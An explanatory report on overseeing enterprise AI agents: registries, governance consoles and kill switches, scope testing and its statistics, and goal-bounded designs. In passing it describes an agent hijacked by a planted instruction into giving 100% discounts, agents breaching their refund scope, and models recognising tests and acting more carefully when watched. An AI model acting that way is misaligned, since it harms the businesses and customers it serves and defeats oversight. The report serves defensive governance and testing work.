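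Companies usually want a called agent to stay within its assigned task, and Microsoft recommends instructing agents to do so. But the experiment suggests that this creates a risk. If the refund agent asks one agent to confirm the damage and another to pay, each may do its part correctly without checking whether the customer should get the money. The retailer can reduce this risk by putting the overall refund rule in the payment action's code.

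But some rules can't be written as code, and the most obvious remedies for those didn't work reliably. Having agents review one another's work made little difference, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems and could withhold approval. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a single agent responsible for the safety of the whole system.

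That remedy conflicts with the principle of least privilege, because the safety lead could change any file in the project. A retailer that copied this design would create the kind of powerful agent that a weaker one might enlist. The retailer could instead let the lead read everything and stop a payment but not make one. The safety reviewers performed poorly, which is a reason to test this version before relying on it. The evidence so far also comes only from Claude models, on tasks where the agents shared a workspace and had no separate business accounts.

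## Agent registries and governance consoles

A company can't narrow an agent's permissions or cap its refunds without knowing the agent exists. Agents are easy to lose track of because each platform keeps its own record of them. In an example from Microsoft, a sales team builds agents in Agentforce, a data team uses Databricks and developers use Amazon Bedrock, so administrators have to check three systems to find them all. An employee may also run an agent on a laptop, and none of those systems would list it.

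An agent registry lists a company's agents and records each one's owner, permissions and status. Vendors usually sell it as part of a governance console, which lets administrators view the agents and, in some cases, intervene.

### What a registry contains

ServiceNow's *Managing AI assets* (2026) describes a list that gives each asset's name, vendor, manager, lifecycle phase, status and risk classification. The assets include models, prompts and datasets as well as agents. Microsoft's registry shows where an agent comes from, who owns it and which tools it uses.

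A registry would list the retailer's refund agent with an owner in customer service and two tools, one for looking up orders and one for paying refunds. The entry might look the same whether or not the refund tool's code rejects amounts above $200, so someone who wants to know how much the agent can pay still has to read the code.

Agents get into a registry in three ways:

- **Automatically.** Microsoft adds agents to its registry when companies build them with Copilot Studio, Microsoft Foundry (its platform for developers) or the agent builder in Microsoft 365 Copilot. ServiceNow does the same for agents on its own platform.
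- **Through a connector.** An administrator gives the console credentials for another platform, and the console copies that platform's list of agents. In the preview version that Microsoft documents, an administrator has to press a button to update the copy, so an agent built since the last update is missing.
- **By hand.** Developers can register agents they have built themselves. According to ServiceNow's *Exploring Super Intelligence Control Tower* (2026), staff also register the servers that offer tools to agents, and each server needs approval before it joins the inventory.

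A connector may need more access than its purpose suggests. For Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft asks for a key that can run and delete agents as well as list and read them. Anyone who stole this key could start the retailer's refund agent. In November 2026 Microsoft announced connections that don't require a stored key. These make theft harder but don't reduce what a connection may do.

A registry can list an agent that nobody has reviewed. ServiceNow divides assets into "managed" and "unmanaged". Assets that its console discovers start as unmanaged, while those that staff create in the console start as managed. ServiceNow's *Enable or disable the management of an AI asset* (2026) explains that staff can't run any processes on an unmanaged asset, including risk assessments. An agent that the company didn't know about is therefore likely to begin with the least oversight, unless an administrator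 has written a rule that changes its status automatically.

### Four powers of a console

Vendors use words such as "govern" and "manage" for four different powers.

| Power | What it requires | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| List | Permission to read the other platform's records | An administrator learns that the agent exists and can pay refunds |
| Observe | Records of what the agent does, sent by the platform that runs it | The administrator notices nine refunds to one customer |
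| Change settings | An interface through which the console can alter the agent | The administrator lowers the ceiling from $200 to $100 |
| Block | An interface for stopping the agent, or control of something it needs, such as its credentials | The administrator stops the agent, or software rejects its tenth refund |

Only the last two powers limit the agent. Listing and observing help people decide where a limit is needed, but they don't stop the nine refunds, which go out before anyone notices them.

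A console's powers are usually greatest over agents from the same vendor. The next table shows how far three consoles reach beyond that.

| Power over other vendors' agents | ServiceNow AI Control Tower | MuleSoft Agent Fabric | Microsoft Agent 365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | Agents on connected platforms | Agents that the company registers | Agents on connected platforms |
| Observe | Where the other platform supplies detailed records | Requests that pass through MuleSoft's gateway | On some connected platforms |
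| Change settings | Permissions in a signed credential, announced in October 2026 | Rules on the gateway, outside the agent | Whatever the other platform's interface allows |
| Block | Agents on two Amazon services and, in part, Google's Vertex AI | Access to language models behind the gateway | Access that depends on a Microsoft identity (preview) |

### ServiceNow AI Control Tower

ServiceNow made AI Control Tower generally available in May 2025. SecurityInfoWatch's *ServiceNow launches AI Control Tower* (2025) listed monitoring and managing every agent, "native or third-party", as a feature. A year later, Techzine (2026) described that first version as entirely focused on ServiceNow's own platform. ServiceNow's *Combined AI Control Tower release notes for upgrades from Xanadu to Zurich* (2026) fits Techzine's account better, because it mentions discovery of agents on Amazon Bedrock and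 Azure AI Foundry only starting with the Zurich release, which came after the first version. A connector for Salesforce followed in March 2026.

In May 2026 ServiceNow announced 30 more integrations, including SAP, Oracle and Workday. SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow bids to become the control tower for enterprise AI* (2026) also reported closer monitoring of running agents and a gateway for controlling outside AI systems. Techzine reported that general availability was planned for August 2026. The company now calls the product Super Intelligence Control Tower, although many of its pages still use the old name.

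Techzine found that ServiceNow could observe agents well on the big cloud companies' platforms, which produce detailed records in a common format. Amazon's and Microsoft's platforms do this by default, while customers have to turn it on for Google's. Agents in business software were harder to observe. Workday's records, for example, were much less detailed, and Techzine suggested that such companies have little reason to open their platforms to a competitor's console.

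The console's settings mostly concern ServiceNow's own AI, such as which model providers it may use and which features need approval. For other vendors' agents, ServiceNow offers AI Passport, a signed credential that lists an agent's identity, owner, permitted actions and accessible systems. In *ServiceNow adds AI agent controls and employee automation tools*, Gillin (2026) describes a demonstration with another vendor's customer service agent, which ServiceNow had restricted to refunds below $25. An $18 refund went through, and software rejected a $40 refund at runtime.

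The passport limits what an outside agent can do, but like a delegation token, it works only where software checks it and the agent has no other way to pay. ServiceNow says other companies can also issue and verify these credentials because the specifications are open, and how much the passport protects will depend on how many companies do so.

### Command Center and Agent Fabric

Salesforce introduced two consoles in 2025. Agentforce Command Center mainly lets a company monitor how its Agentforce agents are performing. Makers change an agent's topics and actions in the builder instead. MuleSoft Agent Fabric is for companies with agents from several vendors and combines a registry with Agent Broker and MuleSoft's gateway.

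Agent Fabric can block another vendor's agent without that vendor's cooperation. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes a policy that cuts off an agent's access to its language model, without which the agent can't choose a next step.

The policy works only if the company registers the agent, gives it an identity that the gateway can verify, and applies the policy to every route through which the agent reaches a model. A blocked agent can still use any route that lacks the policy. The feature also works only on gateways that the company runs itself. It suits agents built by the retailer's developers, because all of those agents' model requests can be sent through the gateway. A Copilot Studio agent normally gets its model through Microsoft, so its requests would probably never reach MuleSoft.

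A second policy checks for suspicious behaviour, such as leaking personal data or trying to gain more access. If an administrator turns it on without adding any rules, it detects nothing and lets every request through. A person has to review each flagged agent before MuleSoft blocks it, which prevents false alarms from stopping useful work but lets a faulty agent keep running during the review.

### What Salesforce announced in September 2026

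On 10 September 2026 Salesforce announced the Trusted Enterprise AI Harness, a plan to combine its products into one foundation for agents. Its six parts are context, agency, action, governance, security and models. Salesforce illustrates them with the question "Can we fulfill this order today?" To answer it, an agent needs the customer's contract and the current stock, a decision about what to do, a way to reserve the goods, and rules about what it may promise.

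A new console, the AI Control Plane, sits above these parts. According to Salesforce, companies will be able to use it to register agents from any vendor, set their identities and policies, observe them and control their cost. These descriptions cover all four powers but don't specify which ones will work on which vendors' agents.

Customers could already buy many of the underlying products in September, including Agentforce, MuleSoft and Data 360. Salesforce had only announced the new capabilities and the unified interface, which were due to start rolling out in early fiscal 2028. Keenan (2026), in *Rohan Kumar’s Enterprise Harness Just Became a Product*, puts this at February 2027 at the earliest and notes that Salesforce had not set a price. Rohan Kumar, Salesforce's head of platform and engineering, told reporters that parts of the security and cost management capabilities still had to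 be built. Keenan, who is a paid adviser to Salesforce, says ServiceNow and Microsoft were already selling similar consoles. A company choosing one in late 2026 should therefore judge Salesforce on Command Center and Agent Fabric.

### Microsoft Agent 365

Microsoft (2025) introduced Agent 365 on 18 November 2025 as a "control plane" that provides a registry, access control, visualisation, interoperability and security. It became generally available on 1 May 2026. Before its Ignite conference in November 2026, Microsoft (2026) described the product as evolving "from an agentic control plane into an AI observability platform". The new description emphasises monitoring more, although Microsoft also announced new controls at the conference.

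Microsoft distinguishes between registering an agent and observing it, and its table of partners' agents has separate columns for "Registered" and "Observable". On connected platforms that support observation, administrators can see what someone asked an agent, which tools and models it used, and whether it succeeded.

A console that can delete an agent may not be able to edit it. Microsoft requests permission to delete Amazon Bedrock agents but not to edit them, and the minimum set of permissions for Google's Vertex AI is similar. An administrator could therefore remove the retailer's refund agent through the connection but couldn't lower its refund ceiling. Deletion is a drastic response to a wrong setting, particularly if nobody has kept a copy of the agent.

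In November Microsoft also began giving other vendors' agents an identity in Entra. Support was due to cover Agentforce, ServiceNow and nine other platforms by the end of December 2026. Administrators can revoke this identity, but that may not stop the agent. For example, an Agentforce service agent has its own Salesforce user account, which may stay active after the Entra identity is revoked. The retailer should try revoking a test agent's identity before relying on this in an emergency.

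### An agent that is registered but has too much access

An agent's registry entry can be accurate even when the agent has permissions it doesn't need. For example, a refund agent may be listed with the right owner and tools but run under an account that can also read payroll and delete orders. Monitoring the agent won't reveal the problem either, as long as it only looks up orders and pays refunds.

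Some consoles check for agents with excessive access. ServiceNow's console flags agents that run as privileged users and dormant agents, which keep their access though nobody uses them. Flagging an agent doesn't remove its permissions, so someone has to change the account. ServiceNow says it can also adjust excessive permissions with technology from Veza, an identity security company it acquired.

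*ServiceNow ties agent containment to business context* (Anthony, 2026) reports an interview in which Bhakti Pitre, who works on AI security at ServiceNow, described a related case. An agent is allowed to give discounts of up to 10%, but an attacker plants an instruction and it starts giving 100%. Pitre's response is to "pull the plug". That would prevent further losses, but a check in the discount action would have prevented the first loss, with or without a registry.

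### An agent outside every connector

Suppose a developer at the retailer writes a script that uses a language model to clear a backlog of refund claims. The script runs on a company server in a container (a self-contained software package) and uses a key to the payment system to pay customers. No connector covers the script, and the developer hasn't registered it.

ServiceNow promises on its *Super Intelligence Control Tower* page to inventory any agent automatically "with no blind spots". But Techzine found that ServiceNow couldn't monitor an agent in such a container without extra work. Anthony writes that no single provider can see every layer an agent touches.

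Vendors have started to search for such agents outside agent platforms. Microsoft can look for them on employees' Windows computers and block some through Intune, its device management software. Cloud Wars describes the initial support as limited to certain agents. Microsoft's search might find an assistant on the developer's laptop, but not necessarily a script on a server.

A more dependable solution is for the payment system to accept payments only from registered agents, each with its own credentials, and for the retailer to withdraw the old shared key. The developer's script would then fail at the first refund, giving the developer a reason to register it and making the registry part of an enforced limit.

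This still doesn't cover agents that act through a person's account. If the script signs in as the developer, the payment system may not be able to tell it from the developer working quickly. A limit on how much each employee can refund in a day would apply to both.

### What a count of agents shows

Companies had registered 50 million agents in Agent 365 by November 2026. This shows that the registry is widely used, but it is much weaker evidence that companies control what their agents do. Agents built with Microsoft's own tools join the registry automatically, so the count can rise each time an employee builds one, even if nobody has decided what it may do. The count covers all registrations since launch, so it may also include agents that companies have since deleted.

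Counts from different consoles aren't comparable. Techzine reports that ServiceNow monitors 1,600 AI assets internally, but assets can be datasets or prompts as well as agents. An agent can also appear in several registries, or twice in the same one. ServiceNow has added a feature that looks for assets with the same function so that staff can merge duplicate entries.

A count also can't show how many agents are missing. A retailer with 40 registered agents might have 40 in total or 90. If it searches its servers and laptops and finds five unregistered agents, it learns more about the registry's coverage than it could from the 40 entries.

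The retailer could better judge its control by measuring what share of its agents have an owner who still works there, how many run under privileged accounts, and how many an administrator can actually stop. A company that can stop all 12 of its agents within a minute has more control than one that can stop only ten of its 40.

### Whether the consoles can govern one another

ServiceNow, Microsoft and Salesforce each present their own console as the place to manage every vendor's agents. One objection is that they can't all fill that role. Josh Bersin's *ServiceNow Bets Big on Enterprise AI With Vision of Managing Everything* says that Microsoft and Workday have the same vision as ServiceNow, and that it is unclear how ServiceNow would enforce the business rules in Workday's or SAP's software.

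The claims are compatible when it comes to listing agents, because several consoles can hold a copy of the same entry. ServiceNow and Microsoft have done the most to make this work. *Can ServiceNow and Microsoft Deliver Unified Oversight for AI Agents?* (Kirkpatrick, 2025) reported the first links between ServiceNow's AI Control Tower and Microsoft's Agent 365 in November 2025. CX Today still described the integration as a preview in its coverage of ServiceNow's 2026 conference.

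Later ServiceNow release notes explain how a company can publish a ServiceNow agent so that Microsoft's software can discover it. Staff can publish only managed agents, either from the agent's record or while adding the agent to the inventory. In the other direction, techpartner.news' *ServiceNow expands AI agent governance through deeper integration with Microsoft* says AI Control Tower gains "visibility and governance insights" across agents in Agent 365.

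Publishing an agent makes it easier to find, but doesn't by itself let a Microsoft administrator change the agent's role mask or require approval for one of its tools. ServiceNow also doesn't list Copilot Studio agents among those its kill switch can deactivate. The evidence so far supports the vendors' claims about shared inventories much better than their claims about shared control.

Two consoles that can block the same agent could also have conflicting settings. Suppose an administrator revokes the refund agent's identity in Microsoft's console, and a colleague reinstates the agent in ServiceNow's. If the agent needs both systems to reach the payment system, it stays blocked. If it needs only ServiceNow, it starts paying refunds again, while Microsoft's console may still show it as blocked. The retailer should decide in advance which console's setting overrides the other's for each agent,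 and confirm with a test payment that an agent marked as blocked can't pay anyone.

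## Testing whether an agent stays in scope

A registry entry shows what the refund agent is allowed to do, but the retailer has to test the agent to find out what it does when a customer asks for something else. The agent commits a breach here if it discusses, reads or does anything outside its scope, even if no harm follows.

Enforced limits are easier to test than instructed ones. A developer can call the refund action with $200, $201 and a negative amount, without involving the model, and the code will treat each value the same way every time. Instructed limits need many test conversations, because the model may follow a rule in one and break it in the next.

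### What a scope test contains

| Request | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the scope | A $60 kettle arrived cracked | The agent looks up the order and refunds $60 |
| Outside it | "Write me a cover letter for a job in your shop" | The agent declines and calls no action |
| On the border | A coffee machine that cost $201 arrived broken | The agent pays nothing and hands over to a person |
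| Drifting over several turns | A customer asks about a delivery, mentions that the kettle is now $15 cheaper, says the lid "could count as scratched", and asks for $15 | The agent pays nothing without evidence of damage |

Tests at the edge of an agent's scope work best in pairs that differ in one fact, such as a $200 machine and a $201 machine when the limit is $200. If the agent treats both the same way, it is ignoring the limit.

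Tests that include only permitted tasks can't show whether an agent will go outside its scope. An agent that refunds only damaged goods and one that refunds anyone who asks would both score 100% on a set of honest claims for damaged goods. Testing only forbidden requests is also a mistake, because an agent that refuses everything would pass. Microsoft's *Agent Evaluation in Copilot Studio* therefore recommends both "golden path" tests of common tasks and "guardrail" tests of requests the agent should refuse. It also recommends turning every fault that users find into a permanent test.

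Automatic test generators tend to produce requests that the agent is allowed to answer. Copilot Studio can generate questions from an agent's topics or documents, but Microsoft's *Create or modify a test set to evaluate your agent* warns that these questions are poor at finding gaps in the agent's knowledge. They are also unlikely to include out-of-scope requests, such as one for a cover letter. Generation fails if a question violates the agent's content moderation settings, so the retailer may have to write abusive messages by hand.

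Guides for planning agent tests can devote few of them to forbidden requests. The *eval-suite-planner* from skills.sh, which draws on Microsoft's guidance, suggests 10 to 15 scenarios, with 10–20% of them, or one to three tests, for edge cases and safety.

### What the vendors' tools check

| Tool | Topic | Action | Reply | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentforce Testing Center | Compared with the expected topic | Compared with the expected actions | Meaning, and adherence to instructions | Fixed rules for topics and actions, a language model for replies |
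| Copilot Studio evaluation | Accounts differ | Whether the agent used the expected tools | Keywords, exact text, meaning and general quality | Fixed rules for matches, AI for quality |
| Copilot Studio activity map | Shown | Shown in order | Visible in the test chat | The maker |
| ServiceNow evaluation runs | No separate check | Right tool and right inputs | Part of the score for completing the task | A language model that reads the logs |

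For payments, the action check matters more than the reply check. In an example in Salesforce's *View Test Results*, a user asks an Agentforce agent to change a customer's email address. The expected reply confirms the change. The agent instead asks for permission to make it, but the reply check still passes. Only the action check fails, because the agent hasn't called the action that updates the record. Here the agent was right to ask first, and the maker's expectations were wrong. But if the refund agent wrote "I can't refund price differences" after paying the $15, a check of the reply alone would miss the payment.

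A sample Agentforce test on skills.sh, a directory of instructions for AI agents, asks an order agent for a chocolate cake recipe and expects it to decline politely, but doesn't list any expected actions. The retailer should specify that the agent must call no action. It should also run a test that should fail, to confirm that the software treats an empty list as "no actions" rather than "any actions".

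Makers can also check the values that an action receives. Salesforce's *Customize the Agent Test Spec*, which covers the older Testing Center, explains how to extract an input from the record of a run and compare it with a fixed value. The retailer could use this to fail any test in which the model passes an amount over $200 to the action.

Some breaches leave records that look normal. Microsoft tested a banking support agent with ASSERT, a tool that turns written requirements into test conversations, and found two authorisation failures. In one, the bank's policy was correct but covered only one service. In the other, the structured fields didn't reliably distinguish a coercive request from a legitimate one. The $15 refund could have the same problem. If the model enters "damaged" as the reason, the record looks like that of an honest claim, so a grader has to read the conversation to find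 the breach.

### Testing whole conversations

Agentforce offers two ways to test how an agent handles a conversation that drifts. In the first, which Martinez (2025) describes, the maker supplies the earlier messages and the agent answers only the last one. This makes the test easy to repeat, but because the maker also writes the agent's earlier replies, the test can't show whether the agent would have stopped the drift sooner.

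In the second, a language model plays the customer. Salesforce's *AI Agents Are Advancing Rapidly… Is Your Testing Strategy Keeping Up?* (2026) lists ready-made characters such as "frustrated customer" and "distracted user". One built-in score measures how well the agent completes the user's original request. In a scope test, this score can favor an agent that breaks the rule, since that agent gives the customer the $15 they want. Makers can instead define their own score in plain language, for example whether the agent offered money without a record of damage. They can also block a new version of the agent from going live until it passes.

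Agentforce's simulated preview is a safer place to try forbidden requests because, according to Salesforce, a language model generates a made-up response for each action and the action doesn't run. The retailer can see whether the agent requests a $260 refund, but not whether the real code would reject it, so the retailer has to test the code separately.

According to Microsoft's *Run tests with multi-turn conversations*, a set of conversation tests in Copilot Studio can contain up to 20 conversations, each with at most 12 messages, six from each side. The tests therefore can't reproduce a conversation in which the agent gives in on the customer's eighth attempt. The page is inconsistent about whether conversation tests can check which tools the agent used. Its instructions include this check, but its table of methods limits it to single replies. Without the check, the retailer could grade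 what the agent wrote but not whether it paid.

Sources disagree on whether the tool-use check covers topics. The planning guide on skills.sh says it does, but a practitioner's post on 365 Community says makers need a separate product, the Copilot Studio Kit, to check them. The activity map shows which topics and actions the planner chose, but a person has to inspect each conversation, which is practical for 20 tests but tedious for 300. Microsoft also lets companies write custom graders from their own policies, and these suit scope tests better than the general quality score.

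ServiceNow also has a model play the user. Snyder explains that the maker supplies an opening phrase, such as "resolve incident", and four or five sentences about the business. The simulated user then steers the agent towards completing its task, whereas a scope test needs a user who steers it towards something it shouldn't do. For voice agents, ServiceNow's *Generate new conversations from scenarios* (2026) describes a template with a section for forbidden behaviours, which the retailer could use to create such users. These runs change real records, so Snyder warns makers never to use them in a live system.

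ServiceNow's default labels are too lenient for breaches. In ServiceNow's *Agentic evaluation run results* (2026), a task-completion score of 90% or more counts as "Excellent", with the advice "Proceed with confidence". An agent that paid a forbidden refund in ten of 100 tests and did everything else correctly could get this label, even if the grader caught all ten. Companies can change the thresholds and, according to ServiceNow's *Frequently asked questions about agentic evaluations* (2026), write their own measure as a script. The retailer's script could fail every run in which the agent pays a refund that isn't due, and a single failure should be enough to delay the launch.

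### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the agent breaches its scope in a share *p* of conversations. The chance that *n* independent tests show no breach is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
p ≈ 3/n
```

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were higher than this bound, the chance of a clean result would be less than 5%.

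| Tests without a breach | Upper bound on the breach rate | Breaches this allows in 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 14,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The first row is a full set of conversation tests in Copilot Studio. Snyder recommends 100 to 300 samples before a launch, which would give an upper bound of 3% to 1%. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the tests can't show that.

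The bound applies only to conversations like those in the test. If all 300 tests are forbidden requests, breaches could still occur in up to 1% of forbidden requests. If such requests make up 5% of 100,000 conversations, that means at most 50 breaches instead of 1,000, assuming honest requests cause none. The retailer therefore learns more about breaches by testing mainly forbidden and borderline requests, but it needs to estimate how common they are to work out how many conversations could contain a breach.

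If there is a breach in one of the 300 tests, the bound rises to about 1.6%. The retailer may then rewrite an instruction and rerun the same tests until all pass. This shows that the known fault is gone, but it doesn't justify a 1% bound, because the retailer has fitted the agent to those requests. The retailer needs 300 new requests to estimate the rate again.

Mistakes by the grader weaken the bound too. If a grader catches only half of all breaches, 300 tests without an alarm are consistent with a breach rate as high as 2%, not 1%. Microsoft's *Who evaluates the evaluators?* explains how the company measures grader mistakes for Copilot Studio. Its data scientists generate good replies, damage some of them, and count how many damaged replies the grader flags and how many good ones it accepts. Microsoft doesn't give the resulting rates, but a company can test its own grader the same way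 by inserting conversations that contain a known breach.

### Running the same test again

Because an agent's output varies, passing a test once may be luck. Suppose the agent pays the $15 in 5% of conversations where a customer makes that request. One run has a 95% chance of missing the problem. Twenty runs have a 64% chance of catching it at least once, and it takes 59 runs to raise that chance to 95%.

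Running ten requests 30 times each produces 300 tests but shows little about how the agent would handle an eleventh. It makes sense to run most requests once and repeat the few that could cost the most money.

τ-bench, a benchmark that Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2024, made repeated success a standard measure. A language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent has to follow a written policy. Software then compares the final state of the database with the correct one, so an agent fails if it makes a change that the policy forbids.

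The measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* runs of the same task, averaged over the tasks. For a task with *c* successes in *n* runs, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes:

```
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs, its ordinary success rate is 75%. Only 15 of the 70 possible groups of four runs contain no failure, so its pass^4 is 21%. In the original experiments, agents running on GPT-4o succeeded in all eight runs on fewer than a quarter of the shop tasks.

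Models from early 2026 do better but are still inconsistent. Without a guide, GPT 5.4 succeeded in all four runs on fewer than half of Kang and colleagues' airline tasks. That figure counts every kind of failure, including failure to complete a permitted change. A separate figure for tasks the agent should refuse would be more useful to a company concerned about breaches, because an agent that stays within its limits could still score low overall by failing at permitted tasks.

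### CRMArena-Pro and newer policy tests

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) is an early test of agents in business software by Salesforce researchers. It uses two Salesforce systems filled with invented records, one for a company that sells to businesses (29,101 records) and one for a company that sells to consumers (54,569). The test covers 19 kinds of task in sales, customer service and price quotation, with 100 requests of each kind for each company. The agents can search the records but not change them.

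In half of the experiments, the agent received the whole request at once. In the other half, a language model simulated a user who revealed the details gradually, so the agent had to ask for them. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed best of the nine models.

| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Whole request at once | Details over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Selling to businesses | 54.1% | 35.1% |
| Selling to consumers | 58.3% | 30.0% |

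The fall from 58% to 35% in the paper's summary combines the higher figure from each column. The success rate for the consumer company alone fell by almost half. The researchers read 20 of the model's failed conversations and found that in nine of them it hadn't requested all the information it needed.

Another 480 requests were for confidential information: other customers' data, internal figures, and company knowledge such as unpublished prices. With the standard prompt, no model refused more than 3% of them. The agents did not necessarily disclose the information in the other cases, because the grader, GPT-4o, looked only for a refusal or a sign that the agent knew the information was confidential. An agent that searched for the data and failed to find it would also have counted as unaware.

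Huang and colleagues then added an instruction to refuse such requests. For the business-to-business company, the results were:

| Model | Refusals, single request | Refusals, several turns | Change in success on ordinary tasks, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.2% | 26.7% | 20.2% to 16.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.9% | 47.9% | 13.7% to 11.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.2% | 21.3% | 26.5% to 22.7% |
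| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.7% | 1.7% | 22.0% to 28.1% |

The instruction helped most models but was far from reliable, and for the first three it worked less well over several turns. That is a good reason to include conversations that drift in a scope test. The agents also usually became worse at permitted tasks, though Llama 4 Maverick improved at them.

All nine models tested date from 2024 or early 2025, and several generations have followed, so the percentages are weak evidence of how an agent built today would behave. The agents also had no permission limits to block access to secret records. The test design is still useful because it measures refusals and ordinary work separately, and a retailer can do the same with its own requests.

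Later tests check policies in more detail. In EVA, ServiceNow's benchmark for voice agents, a simulated caller speaks to the agent, which must follow a task-specific policy. Hugging Face's *A New Framework for Evaluating Voice Agents (EVA)* explains that software can then verify the final state, as in τ-bench. Microsoft's Agent-Pex compares records of what an agent has done with the agent's written specification and reports any broken rules. It can process thousands of records, including those from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. It could find an agent that reached the right result by breaking a rule, for instance by opening a stranger's order.

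### When test requests are too alike

Language models write most test requests for agents, according to Microsoft. This is quick and allows testing before an agent has any users. But a model asked for 300 customer complaints may write the same 30 complaints in ten wordings each. If the agent treats all ten wordings alike, the 300 tests provide no more information than 30, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to 10%. ServiceNow's method adds to the problem by starting each conversation with the same phrase.

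Microsoft uses a language model to rate generated questions for redundancy, variety in what users want, and how human they sound. This should remove obvious duplicates but is less likely to reveal what is missing. A model that would never generate a customer who writes half in Polish, for example, won't flag that the set lacks one. The simulated users also make mistakes. Huang and colleagues found one faulty user in 20 conversations and called this 5% error rate low, but by the same kind of calculation as above, one in 20 is compatible with a rate of up to about 22%.

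The usual remedy is to test agents on real conversations. According to a Microsoft notice republished by itelio, Copilot Studio makers would be able to turn past conversations into tests from 31 March 2026, with up to 100 recent questions selected from a large collection. ServiceNow can grade the logs of earlier runs.

Tests drawn from real conversations also miss some cases. Microsoft groups customers' questions into themes for testing, but includes only questions that led the agent to generate an answer, so a message that went straight to the refund action might be missing. Few customers attempt fraud, so the retailer still has to write fraud tests itself. Replaying old messages also works poorly once the agent changes, because the customer's second message answers something the new version may not have written. The tests may also contain customers' personal data, which the retailer should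 remove before other makers can read it.

### When a model recognises the test

A second problem is that the model may notice it is being tested and behave more carefully than usual. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models a mix of test and real conversations and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. The models did better on records of agents at work than on ordinary chats.

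Vendors' sample tests contain some easy clues that they are tests. In Salesforce's email example, the new address is "new_email@example.com", which no real customer would have. An order numbered 123456 or a shop with only one customer in its database could also reveal a test.

An agent that recognises a test won't necessarily act differently, and there is little obvious reason for a model to hide a misunderstanding about price matching. But if it does act differently, more tests won't show how it behaves in ordinary use. They would only tighten the 3/n bound on its failure rate in tests it recognises.

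The retailer can remove clues that a conversation is a test by using realistic names, addresses and order histories, and by replaying logged conversations in a copy of its real system. It can also grade real conversations afterwards, so that there is no test for the agent to recognise. ServiceNow's *Enabling evaluations* (2025) describes daily grading of randomly chosen Virtual Agent conversations. However, grading real conversations finds breaches only after they have affected customers.

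The retailer can check refunds without relying on a model's judgement of the conversation. Each month, an employee could draw 300 refunds at random from the payment system and compare them with the warehouse's records of returns and damage. If all 300 are correct, probably no more than about 1% of that month's refunds were wrong, even if the model behaves differently when it is being monitored.

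## Whether limiting permissions limits goals

A refund agent whose payments are all correct can still work towards something the retailer doesn't want, such as getting customers to give up on difficult claims. Most settings on agent platforms restrict what an agent can do. A company can rely on them more if they also restrict what the agent tries to achieve. "Trying" here means only that the agent keeps choosing actions that lead to a certain result and looks for another way when one fails.

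### Two kinds of bound

A permission-bounded agent is limited in what it is able to do, whatever it is trying to achieve. A goal-bounded agent is limited in what it tries to achieve, whatever it is able to do. Both terms apply to a particular outcome, such as paying more than $200 on one order, and each has its own test:

- **Permissions.** Keep all the settings and replace the model with one that tries as hard as possible to bring about the outcome. If the outcome still can't happen, the agent is permission-bounded.
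- **Goals.** Keep the model and its instructions, and give the agent every permission. If it still never tries to bring about the outcome, it is goal-bounded.

An agent can have both bounds, either one or neither.

| | Bounded goal | Open-ended goal |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | An agent settles one claim at a time and can pay at most $200 per order | An agent with the same $200 limit has to close cases as fast as possible |
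| Broad permissions | An agent summarises one complaint while running under an administrator's account | An agent has to raise the shop's profit while running under an administrator's account |

The retailer can tell from its settings which row an agent belongs in. The column is harder to determine because it depends on both what the retailer wrote and how the model interprets its task.

### Theories of bounded goals

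The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people usually decide what would be good enough and take the first option that meets that standard, because comparing every option to find the best takes too much time and information. He called this satisficing. A satisficing business agent would have a target, such as answering within 24 hours, and would get no extra credit for answering faster. This removes the reason to go to extremes but doesn't forbid them, since an agent that closes every case after one minute also meets the target.

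Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a design that limits how far an agent can depart from ordinary behaviour. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. Because its score leaves out something its operators care about, the highest-scoring action may do great damage in that respect.

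A quantilizer needs a score, a fraction *q*, and a record of how often each action occurs in ordinary use. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, with common actions more likely than rare ones. Suppose the retailer has records of 1,000 claims that its staff settled, the score is speed, and the fastest settlement was a blunder that cost $5,000. An agent that always copies the fastest settlement would repeat the blunder every time. With *q* = 0.1, a quantilizer copies one of the 100 fastest at random, so it repeats the blunder an average of once in 100 claims, which costs an average of $50 per claim. Copying any of the 1,000 at random would reduce that average to $5.

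The quantilizer's average cost is ten times higher because choosing from the top tenth makes any action at most ten times as likely. The general rule is:

```
expected harm of a quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of ordinary behaviour
```

This holds even for harms that nobody thought to include in the score. But if the agent makes six separate choices in a conversation, each with *q* = 0.1, a harmful sequence could become up to a million times as likely as it was among staff. A business agent of this kind should therefore make a single choice among complete ways of handling a claim. It would also need a record of work by people who rarely did anything harmful.

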